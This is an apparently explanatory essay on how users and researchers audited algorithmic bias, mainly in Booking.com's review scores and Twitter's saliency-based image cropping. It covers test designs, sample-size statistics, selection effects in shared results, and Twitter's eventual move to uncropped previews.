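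Researchers confirmed the effect independently. Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García (2015), in *Booking.com*, pointed out that other academics had wrongly assumed a scale starting at 0 or 1. The same team compared Booking.com's scores with Priceline's in *Effects of the Booking.com scoring system* (2016) and found the largest distortions among hotels with low and medium scores. This is expected, because a floor of 2.5 raises bad scores the most and leaves a perfect 10 unchanged. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017), in *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, compared ratings of 803 hotels on three sites and found that one site's were up to 37% higher. They also analysed reviews by 162 users who had each discovered the bias on their own.

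Those users warned later guests in their reviews, stated the rating they had meant to give, and tried to work out how the site calculated scores. But a review reaches only people looking at one hotel, and by Shen and colleagues' account, the case got little publicity. Posting elsewhere could attract some attention. After a Reddit user shared a screenshot of the rating form, InsideHook covered the story in *Does One of the Biggest Travel Booking Sites Inflate Its Ratings?*.

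Booking.com later let guests choose an overall score from 1 to 10. Shen and colleagues think the change was probably an indirect result of the guests' audit. In its notice to hotels, which *Major changes to review scoring method on Booking com* reproduces, the company instead credited the hotels' own feedback. Revinate's *Give It To Me Straight, Booking.com!* quotes the same explanation. The company would naturally thank hotels in a notice addressed to them, so the notice does not rule out the guests' influence. But hotels also had their own reason to want the change. Under the old system, a guest who marked every category one step below the top gave a score of 7.5, while one step below the top on the new scale is a 9.

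The business owners thus received far more attention than the guests, although the owners could not prove their claim and anybody could verify the guests' claim. The owners had a forum, and their income was at risk. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that a half-star rise on Yelp made restaurants 30–49% more likely to fill their seats. A misleading hotel score mattered less to each guest. Two of the Twitter cases fit the same pattern. The Apple Card complaint prompted an official investigation within two days based on personal accounts, while Portrait AI users posted many pictures and got little response.

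Publicity in these cases was more closely related to the channel users had and how much they stood to lose than to the strength of their evidence. There are too few cases to treat this as a general rule, but it is a pattern to look for elsewhere. Business owners on Yelp had both a better channel and more to lose, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The 2019 cropping complaint shows that a good channel is not enough by itself.

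### Audits as counterpublics

Shen et al. and Li et al. both describe everyday audits as counterpublics, forums in which members of a disadvantaged group work out their own view of their situation alongside the dominant public debate. The term comes from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who used it to criticise Jürgen Habermas's idea of a single public sphere.

The idea helps explain why a place to talk matters even when everyone has already seen the problem. A business owner whose reviews disappear may blame bad luck or the reviewers. On a forum with others who report the same thing, the owner can come to see it as a shared grievance and decide with them what to demand. The YouTube creators who suspected a bias against LGBTQ+ videos similarly used Twitter and Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, to test new examples, check each other's findings and support the people affected. The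 Booking.com guests had made the same discovery many times over but had nowhere to form a group.

The idea also explains how emotional posts can be useful. Users who read them learn that others object too, which may encourage them to continue when a company denies the problem.

It is less clear how well the term fits the Twitter cases. Li and colleagues write about "mini-counterpublics", small, temporary communities that form around a problem. But most participants in their study posted only once, and the researchers did not ask them whether they felt part of a community or belonged to a disadvantaged group. A few long threads in the cropping case fit the description better than hundreds of isolated tweets about Portrait AI.

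Users often discuss a system's behaviour on a site run by the company they are criticising. Business owners accused Yelp of extortion on Yelp's own forum, and Twitter users complained about its image cropping on Twitter. On such a site, users can test and discuss the system in one place, where they already have an audience, but the company can suppress the discussion. Users who move elsewhere avoid that risk but have to attract enough people to the new site.

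## How users test their suspicions

A user who suspects bias has usually seen one output that fits the suspicion but may fit several innocent explanations equally well. To test the suspicion, users change the input in ways that would affect the output under one explanation but not another. Twitter users publicly tested the site's image-cropping software this way for several days in September 2020. They ruled out some explanations within a day, but few of their tests could support the broader conclusion many people drew, that the software favoured white faces in general.

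### The tests of September 2020

Colin Madland noticed Twitter's cropping while posting a screenshot about the video-calling app Zoom, which kept erasing his Black colleague's head when the colleague used a virtual background. Madland swapped the two halves of the picture, which ruled out the possibility that the software always kept the same side of a wide image. Any other difference between the two faces or their surroundings could still have been the cause. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, replied that facial hair might be a factor, according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020). Davis then ran informal tests, and Gizmodo (2020) reported that the results were mixed.

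On 19 September Tony Arcieri, a cryptographic engineer, tried the same thing with two politicians. He made a tall, narrow picture with Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other and a long white gap between them, so that a preview could show only one. He made a second picture with the order reversed, and both previews showed McConnell. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that other users had retweeted the post more than 76,000 times within two days.

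Arcieri's picture was easy to copy and change, but the two portraits it compared differed in much more than skin colour. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later found, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, that McConnell's portrait was 936 pixels tall and Obama's 838. Users proposed other differences that might matter, and Arcieri and others tested several of them.

| Change to the test | Preview showed | Explanation excluded | Explanations left open |
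|---|---|---|---|
| Positions swapped | McConnell | Position in the picture | Any difference between the portraits |
| Names in the tweet reversed | McConnell | Wording of the tweet | Any difference between the portraits |
| Ties swapped | McConnell | McConnell's red tie | Skin tone, expression, portrait size |
| More Obamas, no white gap | McConnell | The white gap | Skin tone, expression, portrait size |
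| Colours inverted | Obama | Portrait size or face shape as the whole cause | Skin tone, contrast, anything else that depends on colour |
| Obama photo with a higher-contrast smile | Obama | A fixed rule that the white face wins | The smile, or some other difference between the two Obama photos |

It was reasonable to suspect that the tie affected the crop. When Prabhu and colleagues ran the original picture through Apple's cropping software, the highest-scoring point was on McConnell's red tie. Google's software kept Obama in its crop of the same picture.

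The colour inversion is harder to interpret. Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias* described it as making skin colour "a non-issue", but inverting the picture made Obama's face the lighter of the two, so software that favours lighter faces would have switched to Obama, as Twitter's did. The result is slight evidence against a simple rule of picking the strongest contrast, because inversion doesn't change the size of the numerical difference between neighbouring pixels. However, a model trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to inverted ones.

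The smile test, by a user named Kim Sherrell, was the most informative because it showed that the software could pick Obama over McConnell without any change to the colours. The result thus depended on the photograph, and a different portrait at the start might not have produced a viral thread.

Other users tested images without the two politicians. Shen and colleagues list tests that varied the shade and colour of the background, the image contrast, the number of people and their skin tones. Giving both faces the same background removes one difference between them, but it doesn't make them equally conspicuous, because a pale face stands out more against black and a dark face more against white. Changing the contrast can show that contrast affects the crop, but it can show that contrast explains the original result only if everything else stays the same.

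Users also tried cartoon characters and dogs, and each time the preview showed the lighter face, according to City A.M.'s *Twitter apologises over racial bias in image algorithm*. These tests showed that the effect did not require a real human face. One user compared two photographs of Michael Jackson, and the preview showed the one with lighter skin. The person was the same in both photographs, but age, lighting and pose could have differed. An automated account then distorted the picture until little in it looked human, and the preview still showed the area where the lighter face had been.

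Together, these tests make it less likely that the software identified people's race and acted on it. They do not rule out bias, because software that follows brightness or contrast could still leave darker-skinned people out of the previews more often. Position and ties could have explained the results without bias, whereas contrast may be how the bias comes about.

In January 2018, Twitter employees Lucas Theis and Zehan Wang explained in *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* that the company had replaced face detection with saliency, a predicted score for how likely people are to look at each part of an image, as the basis for centring crops. The software therefore had no separate step for finding faces or recognising whose they were. This means it had no explicit rule for choosing among detected faces, but it could still have learned to score some faces higher than others. The model was trained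 on records of where people looked, and people tend to look at faces, text and areas of high contrast.

A few Twitter employees joined the discussion in 2020, and Shen and colleagues write that the users' tests invalidated the employees' statements. Tests of previews could contradict an employee's claim that the results were fair, but they could not show whether the software used face detection, since a face detector and a saliency model may well produce the same crop.

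### Instance-based and comparison-based claims

How much testing a complaint needs depends on what it claims. A single output is enough to establish an instance-based claim, because the system should never produce that output. For example, one genuine screenshot is enough to show that Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas". A claim that the app mislabels Black people more often than white people would need more evidence.

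Testing a comparison-based claim means comparing many outputs across groups, because no single output can prove it. For example, the search that linked Latanya Sweeney's name with an arrest record could not show whether race played a part. An advertiser might have placed such adverts beside every name, or chosen names for some unrelated reason. Sweeney therefore used a formal audit to compare names. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that searches for names perceived as Black were more likely to bring up adverts about arrest records. The paper adds that such adverts can make it harder for a person to get a job.

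One event can support both kinds of claim. The translation of condolences as congratulations was wrong by itself, but users had to compare countries to show that the error depended on nationality.

The claim that Twitter's software favoured white faces is about how often it chose them over Black faces. When two people stand too far apart to fit in one preview, the software has to leave someone out. Even unbiased software would sometimes show only the lighter-skinned person, so one such preview doesn't prove a general pattern. A single preview can still do harm. Madland's preview cut a Black man out of a post about another program that had erased him, and anyone could object to that without claiming that it happened more often to Black people.

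### What a flipped picture can prove

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, explain how the software chose a crop. It divided the picture into a grid and predicted a saliency score for each point. It then cropped the picture to include the highest-scoring point, unless the scores were almost symmetrical from left to right, in which case it kept the centre. The procedure has no random step, so everyone who uploads the same picture gets the same crop for a given shape of preview.

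If the software has no average preference for lighter or darker skin, the lighter-skinned person will get the highest score in half of all possible photo pairs. If position also has no effect, swapping the two photographs does not change which face scores highest. The software will therefore show the lighter-skinned person in both arrangements for half of all pairs, so Madland's two results had a 50% chance of occurring under these conditions.

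Flipping the order of the photographs rules out only position as an explanation. The second preview isn't a second piece of evidence about race. Retweeting doesn't add evidence either, because the tens of thousands of people who see the McConnell preview are all looking at one result. Users need different photographs to get more evidence. If they picked six unrelated pairs at random, all six would come out the same way by chance only about 3% of the time.

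Real preferences may be much weaker than that, and detecting them takes more pairs. Researchers commonly plan a test so that it has a 5% risk of reporting a preference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a preference of a specified size. If p is the true share of pairs in which the preview shows the lighter-skinned person, the number of pairs needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

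The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. If the true share is 54%, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.04², or 0.0016, so users would need about 1,200 independent pairs. If it is 63.5%, they would need about 105. Both shares are realistic. Twitter's later study found a four-point difference in favour of white people, according to Reuters' *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people* (2021), and the study's figure for white women paired with Black men was 63.5%.

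Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it, because the formula squares that distance. A group of users can therefore detect a strong preference in an afternoon but needs some organisation to detect a weak one.

Of the September 2020 tweets that Li and colleagues classified, roughly 1,100 offered evidence of some kind, close to the number of pairs needed to detect a 54% preference. But some described experiences instead of tests, and many of the tests reused familiar pictures or pictures that someone had chosen for effect, so the tweets cannot be treated as 1,100 independent trials.

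### The test with 92 pairs

Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias who later co-wrote the audit of Twitter, Google and Apple, ran a more systematic test that same weekend. He used photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a public collection with standardised lighting, face position and expression. He posted 92 pictures, each pairing a Black face with a white face on a plain white background. The preview showed the Black face in 52 pictures and the white face in 40. Gizmodo reported this result, as did Prabhu in VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*.

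The Black faces appeared in 56.5% of the previews. The standard error is √(0.565 × 0.435 ÷ 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 67%. Software with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so the test did not establish a preference for Black faces.

The test did not show that the software was unbiased either. With 92 pairs, a test has only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting a true preference of 54%. According to Prabhu, some people still cited the result as proof that the software was not racist. Gizmodo made the opposite mistake when it called the result surprising and contrasted it with the "sheer volume of evidence to the contrary" from informal experiments. Having many examples did not correct for the way users had chosen and shared them.

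Yee and colleagues suggest that the split may have leaned towards Black faces because darker skin contrasts more strongly with the white background. This is plausible but probably incomplete. When Prabhu and colleagues later ran a larger test with the same face collection and a white gap between the faces, the results favoured white men in 294 of 500 pairings with Black men, and white women in 409 of 500 pairings with Black women.

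The later pictures copied the long, narrow format of the McConnell and Obama image. Prabhu's *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”* reports that results on these standardised faces "dramatically flipped" when he and his colleagues changed the picture's dimensions or how they resized the faces. Their audit warns that someone could exploit this to produce whatever result suited a story decided in advance. A confidence interval does not protect against that, because it covers only the chance involved in sampling faces and assumes that the format stays fixed. Users who try several formats and report the most striking result can get a precise estimate that does not hold in another format.

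### How sharing distorts the results

People are more likely to post a result that seems newsworthy. Suppose 1,000 users each test one new pair of photographs. Half of those who see the lighter-skinned person in the preview post the result, but only 5% of those who see the darker-skinned person do. The table shows the results readers would then find on Twitter.

| True share of previews showing the lighter-skinned person | Posts showing the lighter-skinned person | Posts showing the darker-skinned person | Share of posts showing the lighter-skinned person |
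|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 230 | 27 | 89% |
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 54% | 270 | 23 | 92% |

In all three cases about nine posts in ten show the lighter-skinned person, even if nobody lies or edits a picture. A reader cannot tell from the posts whether the software favours lighter skin, darker skin or neither. More users would not help, because 100,000 of them with the same habits would produce the same percentages.

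Users can also select results before posting. If the software is equally likely to show either person, a user who tries five pairs has a 97% chance of getting at least one preview that shows the lighter-skinned person. If the user posts only that preview, readers see apparent evidence of bias and never learn about the other four tests.

At the time, a reader who commented on Hackaday's *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter's Cropping Algorithm* (2020) hesitated to draw conclusions without knowing whether users had cherry-picked the results. Input's *Is Twitter's image cropping algorithm racially biased?* reported that some of the users' experiments, "especially the more in-depth ones", were less conclusive. One would expect this if short posts mostly showed striking examples while longer tests also included the dull ones.

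Researchers can contribute to the distortion too. Prabhu had planned a larger experiment and a Twitter account to publish its results, but told VentureBeat he was reconsidering. He doubted that saliency cropping was ethical at all, and he feared that people would use the 40 to 52 split to deny racism. His fear was reasonable, given how some had already used it. But withholding results that might help the other side skews the published results further and gives the company a good reason to dismiss them. Publishing the split with its confidence interval would have shown that neither side could rely on it.

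### Added difficulties with generative models

Twitter's cropping was unusually easy to test because the same picture always got the same crop and users could open the full image to see what the preview had left out. Programs that generate text or pictures usually offer neither advantage.

The outputs of generative AI systems normally include a random element, so two people who enter the same request get different results. If an image generator draws a man for "a doctor" 80% of the time, a user who asks for four pictures will get four men about 41% of the time. If it draws men and women equally often, the user will still get four men about 6% of the time. Users therefore need many outputs for each request. They also need many different requests, because a thousand pictures of doctors give a precise estimate of how often the generator draws doctors as men but reveal little about how it draws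 nurses or judges.

Randomness also makes a report difficult to refute. If an output appears once in 100 attempts on average, a second user who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. One genuine output is enough to support an instance-based claim, however rarely it occurs, but users making a comparison-based claim need to count all the outputs, including the unremarkable ones.

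The company may also change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without telling anyone. If a harmful output stops appearing, the company may have fixed it, or the second group of users may have missed it by chance. Users can partly deal with this by repeating a few fixed requests every day. A sudden change in the results suggests that tests from before and after it should not be counted together. The same problem affects systems that are not generative. Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, three students at Bern University of Applied Sciences, looked again at the McConnell and Obama case. Judging by the title of their account, *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*, they could say only that the company had apparently fixed the fault.

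A screenshot of a generative model's output is weaker evidence of bias than the public previews were for Twitter's image cropping. Anyone can edit the text of a screenshot or leave out an earlier message that told the model to answer offensively. Personal settings and stored conversations can also affect the output. A link to the full conversation, if the product provides one, is better evidence because it shows the earlier messages. The evidence is stronger still if people who don't know the original poster can reproduce the output, although failing to reproduce a rare output doesn't prove that the screenshot was fake.

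### A simple protocol

The remedy for most of these problems is to decide what to test before seeing any results, and then to count all of them. Twitter's own test before it launched the software offers a useful pattern. As Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes it, staff combined two faces from different demographic groups in each picture and randomised their order. A group of users testing a similar claim could do the following:

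1. Write down the claim and what would count for and against it, for example "the preview shows the lighter-skinned person in more than half of the pairs".
2. Take the photographs from a public collection, pair them at random and use each photograph once. Choose one picture size and one background for all the pairs, and decide the order of each pair by tossing a coin.
3. Fix the number of pairs in advance. About 100 will usually reveal a strong preference, while a weak one needs about 1,200, which 60 people could cover with 20 pairs each.
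4. Publish the list of pairs before anyone uploads them, so that readers can see if a result is missing.
5. Enter every result in one shared table, with the date, the device and a link to the picture.
6. Report the overall share with its margin of error. For shares near 50%, the margin is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which is 10 percentage points for 100 pairs and 3 for 1,200.
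7. Ask another group to repeat the test with different photographs and a different background, and publish both results even if they disagree.

To test a generative model, the group would replace the pairs with a fixed list of prompts, generate the same number of outputs for each, and agree beforehand how to classify them.

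## What measurement showed about Twitter's cropping algorithm

In May 2021, eight months after users began testing Twitter's previews in public, Yee and two colleagues at the company published the counts that the users had lacked. They confirmed the complaint that the software preferred white people to Black people, though the preference was modest. They also found that it preferred women to men, the reverse of a second complaint. They saw no sign that it cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads, as a third complaint claimed, but another team later disputed that result using different photographs.

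### How the software found its focus

Twitter's engineers wrote that the face detector they used until 2018 often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that weren't there. The saliency model that replaced it was trained on eye-tracking data, so a high score means that people are likely to look at a spot, not necessarily that the spot matters most or that the person posting the picture wanted to show it.

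The best saliency models were too slow to process every upload, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller network to imitate several large ones, then removed parts that took a lot of computation and added little accuracy. In *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018), Lucas Theis and three co-authors reported that the resulting network was ten times faster than a leading one and equally accurate on a standard set of pictures. That accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show whether the errors affect one group more than others.

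The finished system cropped around the highest-scoring point, or at the centre if the scores were nearly symmetrical. It checked for symmetry by reducing the scores to a 10-by-10 grid and comparing the left half with the right. It trimmed either the width or the height, and cropped again for each preview shape, so a phone and a computer could show different parts of the same picture.

Yee and colleagues did not examine whether the eye-tracking data itself contributed to any bias, but *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that it might have. It finds that people from different social and political groups tend to look at the same places in a picture, but for different lengths of time. A model trained on the combined data then predicts some groups' viewing better than others', and the study lists image cropping among the uses this affects.

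### The test for demographic parity

Demographic parity is the condition that a system selects members of different groups at equal rates. Here, the software "selects" a person if the highest-scoring point falls on them. Take a set of pictures that each show one person from group a and one from group b. By Yee and colleagues' definition, the software fails parity to the disadvantage of group a if:

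P(R = 1 | A = a) ÷ P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

R = 1 means the top point is on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the amount of inequality tolerated. Suppose the top point falls on the person from group a in 46% of pictures and on the person from group b in 54%. The ratio is then 0.85, which fails the test if ε is 0.1 but passes if it is 0.2. Because the result depends on the choice of ε, the distance from an even split is more informative, and the researchers presented their results this way.

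The researchers took 4,073 photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The celebrities were all listed in the US Library of Congress's catalogue of names, and the researchers left out pictures from before 1950 to avoid black-and-white ones. They compared four subgroups: 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women. These add up to only 2,788, presumably because the researchers dropped groups that were too small.

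The four subgroups form six pairs, and the researchers tested each pair 10,000 times. Each time, they drew one random picture from each of the two subgroups, joined the pictures side by side, ran the model and noted which picture contained the highest-scoring point.

Women had the top point in 58% of comparisons with men, and white people had it in 54% of comparisons with Black people. The racial preference was stronger among women, at 7 points above an even split, than among men, at 2 points. The gender and racial preferences added up, and white women had the top point in 63.5% of pairs with Black men. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) called the overall gender result an "8% difference from demographic parity". The paper measures that difference from 50%, so it means a split of 58 to 42, although it could easily be read as 54 to 46.

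The second team, Prabhu and colleagues, covered the same six pairings in their tall-format test of standardised portraits. The table shows how often Twitter's software favoured the first group in each study. The last column gives pooled percentages, calculated by adding up the second team's raw counts.

| Comparison | Celebrity photographs, side by side | Standardised portraits, tall format |
|---|---|---|
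| Women over men | 58% | 66% |
| White people over Black people | 54% | 70% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

Both studies support the users' claim about race and contradict the claim that the software generally preferred men. The largest overall gap in Twitter's study disadvantaged men, which users had not complained about. The 2019 preview could still have been unfair to the two women it showed, since a general preference for women does not mean every crop favours them.

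The studies disagree on the size of the racial gap, which is to be expected because the format of the pictures affects the results so much. The direction of the gap also depends on the software. With the same tall pictures, Apple's model favoured the Black man over the white man in 363 of 500 cases. Google's software kept the Black man in 265 and the white man in 128, and cropped to the blank middle in the rest. If users had posted such pictures on a site that used Apple's model, they might have accused it of the opposite bias.

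### How far Twitter's figures extend

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 percentage point for each comparison. This covers only the chance involved in drawing pairs from their collection, not the chance involved in which photographs the collection contained, and some subgroups were small. The collection had 213 photographs of white women, so with 10,000 draws per comparison, each photograph appeared about 47 times.

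If the outcome depends mainly on how highly each photograph scores, the standard formula for comparing two ranked samples (the one behind the Mann–Whitney test) gives a rough margin of error of 4.5 points for white and Black women and 2.8 points for white and Black men. The 7-point gap among women is larger than its margin, but the 2-point gap among men is not, so another set of celebrities might have shown no racial gap among men, at least in this format.

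The racial categories also limit the result. A table in the supplement by Prabhu and colleagues lists the Wikidata ethnic labels that Twitter's researchers used to assign race. The researchers counted two labels as Black (African Americans and the Yoruba people of West Africa) and ten as white, including English people, Serbs, Greeks, Armenians and American Jews. They could not include anyone whose entry had no ethnic label, which probably explains why the collection had so few white women. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that people of the same ancestry can look very different and suggest that skin tone would relate more directly to the model's visual input.

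In his critique, Prabhu calls this classification arbitrary and objects that Twitter refused to share the list of images. The company replied that the images were not its to share and that the paper described how to rebuild the collection by search. Others can repeat that search, but Wikidata changes, so they may get different people. Twitter did publish its model and code, which Prabhu praises. Without them, nobody outside the company could have run the second study in this form.

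### Why separate scoring changed the racial result

To find out where the gaps came from, Yee and colleagues also ran the model on each photograph alone and compared the highest scores for every possible pair. Women still had an advantage over men. Among men, the racial advantage switched from white men to Black men, and among women, the advantage for white faces shrank.

The scores changed because the model takes the whole picture into account. A face that stands out against its own background may stand out less once another photograph is next to it. Most pictures in the collection had dark backgrounds, and the researchers suggest that lighter skin contrasted more strongly with the joined image. When two photographs differed in height, they had also filled the gap with black. That filling probably isn't the cause, because the results were similar when they scaled all the photographs to the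 same height.

Contrast within the face may matter too, because the top point sometimes fell on a person's eye, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin. In a smaller comparison, the model favoured Asian people over Black people 62% of the time and over white people 60% of the time (both ±4 percentage points). These results fit the contrast explanation, since the researchers describe the Asian faces as having similar skin to the white faces but darker eyes.

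Yee and colleagues call these explanations speculative. Background contrast alone does not explain the results for the tall pictures, where the software favoured white faces even though the gap was white.

The joined pictures are closer to what users complained about, since a preview can leave someone out only when two people share a picture. But they are still artificial, because two people in an ordinary photograph usually have the same lighting and background, while the celebrities were photographed separately. The separate scores are useful mainly as a clue to the cause.

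Yee and colleagues add that contrast would not excuse the racial gap. They compare the case to colour film, which Kodak standardised using photographs of white women, so darker-skinned people came out underexposed.

### How the top point enlarges small differences

Twitter's software used only the highest-scoring point, a rule called argmax. Suppose a picture shows two people and the model gives one a score of 0.51 and the other 0.49. The software shows the first person every time, even though the scores are almost equal. If it chose between them at random in proportion to their scores, it would show the second person in 49% of previews.

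Over many pictures, the cropping rule can turn a slight average difference in score between groups into a noticeable gap. If the score differences between paired faces follow a bell curve, the rule will favour one group in 54% of pairs when the average difference is only a tenth of the standard deviation. Pose, lighting and expression would then account for most of the difference in score between any two faces.

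Sharing adds to the effect, because a few pictures reach far more people than the rest. If the preview of a widely shared picture leaves somebody out, a very large audience sees the same omission and may come to associate the event with the person who was shown. Yee and colleagues call this amplification "argmax bias". They illustrate it with a picture of several AI researchers, in which choosing the second-highest-scoring point would have moved the crop from the bottom of the image to the top. They did not measure how much argmax bias contributed to the gaps they found and left that for later work.

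The rule alone does not favour any group. If scores did not differ between groups, it would choose each group about equally often over enough pictures, although each preview would still leave out a person who had scored nearly as high.

### The dispute over crops of women's bodies

Shen and colleagues say the preview in the 2019 complaint showed the men's heads and the women's chests. Similar examples circulated in 2020, and some users feared that the eye-tracking data reflected how heterosexual men look at women. Both research teams discuss this as the "male gaze", the film theorist Laura Mulvey's term for the way films present women as objects for men to look at.

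Yee and colleagues tested the claim on 100 randomly chosen pictures of men and 100 of women. Each picture was at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide, which made a full-length view more likely, and had more than one high-scoring region, so the crop could centre on something other than the head. For each gender, at most three of the 100 crops missed the head. Those crops centred on things such as a badge or the number on a sports shirt. The researchers saw the same pattern in ten more pictures of each gender that showed bare skin, and with another publicly available model.

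The researchers called this analysis preliminary. Three misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5%, and a random sample of celebrity pictures may contain few of the situations that cause trouble.

Prabhu and colleagues collected examples that users had posted and noticed that all were tall, full-length photographs from red-carpet events with company logos in the background. They then gathered 336 such photographs of women from seven albums that Walt Disney Television had published on Flickr, ran Twitter's software on them, and sorted the crops by hand. In 138 photographs (41%), the crop showed the body in the way users had complained about.

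The cause was much the same as in Twitter's own study. In the bad crops, the top point was on a logo or a fashion accessory. Some crops were good only by luck, because the top point was on a logo near the face. Google's software failed to include the whole face in only three pictures, and Apple's model always focused on the face.

The team gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 46% for the rate of bad crops, but calculated it as if the pictures were independent. Photographs in the same album often share a backdrop, and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% between albums. In the three albums from the ESPYs, a sports awards ceremony, 83 of 124 crops were bad, compared with 55 of 212 in the other four albums. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which events the team chose.

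The two results are compatible. If logo backdrops caused every bad crop, and the software failed on 41% of pictures with such a backdrop, they would need to make up only about 7% of a random sample to produce three misses in 100. The designs answer different questions:

| | Twitter's test | The red-carpet test |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 of men and 100 of women, random within the criteria | 336 of women, chosen for their logo backdrops |
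| Crops that missed the head or showed the body | At most 3% for each gender | 41% |
| Can show | Roughly how common the fault is in tall celebrity pictures, and whether it differs greatly by gender | That the fault is common in a real and recurring situation |
| Cannot show | How the software behaves in situations that the sample rarely includes | How common the fault is on Twitter as a whole, or whether women fare worse than men |

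Neither study supports the idea that the software had learned to look for women's bodies, but the second shows that women photographed at certain events had good reason to complain. Men in front of the same logos might have received equally bad crops, but nobody tested this. Even if the crops were equally bad, a crop to a woman's chest can do harm that a crop to a man's chest does not, because viewers see it in the context of a long history of treating women as sexual objects.

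It is still unclear why Twitter's model reacted so strongly to logos. *Future research directions*, a page on Prabhu's website, lists this as an open question, along with the effect of compressing a model. According to the page, compressed models often stay accurate on familiar kinds of pictures but become more prone to errors on unfamiliar ones. Prabhu also suspects that Twitter used undisclosed training data, because the 2018 engineering post mentions "third-party saliency data" while Yee and colleagues list three public collections. The phrase may simply refer to those collections, which came from outside the company.

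Prabhu's most useful criticism is that Twitter's researchers did not use the many bad crops that users had already collected. Those examples could not have shown how often the fault occurred, but they did indicate what to test. The second team found the logo problem by asking what the users' pictures had in common, then tested a larger set of pictures chosen without regard to how they were cropped.

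### Why parity would not have been enough

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop pictures, for reasons that would apply even if every comparison had come out at exactly 50%. Their main concern is representational harm, meaning harm done by how a person or group is depicted, stereotyped or left out. Demographic parity measures how often people appear but does not measure what it means for them to appear. In their example of a picture showing a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, leaving out the darker-skinned person means something different if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals. The model cannot distinguish these situations, and the parity test would count them as the same.

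The researchers also question the assumption that every picture has a best, or at least acceptable, crop that eye-tracking data can predict. People post pictures to make a point, and the part of the picture that matters to that point may not be the most eye-catching. Colin Madland's post was about his colleague, and even a model that treated racial groups equally overall could have cropped the colleague out.

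Prabhu goes further and argues that saliency itself is poorly defined. He points out that Twitter's paper describes it variously as interest, importance and what makes a desirable thumbnail. He also notes that people's attention moves around a picture over time, while the model produces one fixed map. His example is a photograph from the 2020 US vice-presidential debate, in which a fly sat on a candidate's head. Many people talked about the fly, but the model gave it little or no weight and gave most weight to the candidate's face.

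The case for removal rests on a judgement about who should decide, and no measurement of the gaps could settle it. Yee and colleagues did not ask users what they would prefer, and recommended further studies to find out. They also accept that automatic cropping may be suitable where audiences are smaller and the content less sensitive. Their comparison of the alternatives shows that each has a cost:

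| Alternative | What it improves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the focus at random, in proportion to the scores | The top-scoring face no longer wins every time | The same picture can get different crops |
| Use an average of the high-scoring points | One point no longer decides the crop | The focus may fall between two people |
| Let the poster pick from a few high-scoring points | The poster has some control | None of the points may be suitable |
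| Let the poster pick any point | The poster has full control | It adds a step that many people may not want |
| Show the whole picture | It needs no model, and nobody is cut out | Very tall or wide pictures become too small to read |

### From "tested for bias" to uncropped previews

When complaints spread in September 2020, Twitter replied that it had already tested the model. Lighthouse3's *All Tech is Trash* quotes Zehan Wang, who had worked on the model, as writing that studies in 2017 had found no significant bias by ethnicity or gender. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reported a similar statement from the company, which added that there was "more analysis to do".

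On 1 October 2020 Twitter described the earlier test, in which staff had compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women, using 200 pictures for each comparison. If the software favoured one group 54% of the time, a test of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. At 58%, the chance would be about 60%. Twitter could therefore truthfully say that it had found no evidence of bias, even if the software had the gaps that its researchers later measured. The earlier test was too small to establish that the software was fair, although a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database said that the 2021 analysis "found the opposite".

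In the same post Twitter admitted that it should have published its test when it launched the feature and should have anticipated the potential for harm. It promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to show people how a picture would appear before they posted it. The company still maintained that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. Twitter therefore committed to changing the product before it had measured the problem properly, and users' complaints are the most obvious reason it did so.

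In March 2021 Twitter began testing uncropped pictures with a small group of phone users, and it extended them to the rest in early May. It published its researchers' results on 19 May and concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". The study was published too late to have prompted the change, although managers may have seen the results earlier. The company later held a contest, called a bias bounty, that paid outsiders for evidence of further harms from the same model.

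The change applied only to mobile feeds at first, according to the photography site Fstoppers. iMore's *Twitter is now showing full-sized images on the web* later reported that it had been extended to the website. Twitter had promised full previews for pictures of standard shape and warned that very long or wide ones might need different treatment. The picture of McConnell and Obama, about five times as tall as it was wide, was one of those exceptions.

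## How users found hidden prompt rewriting in image generators

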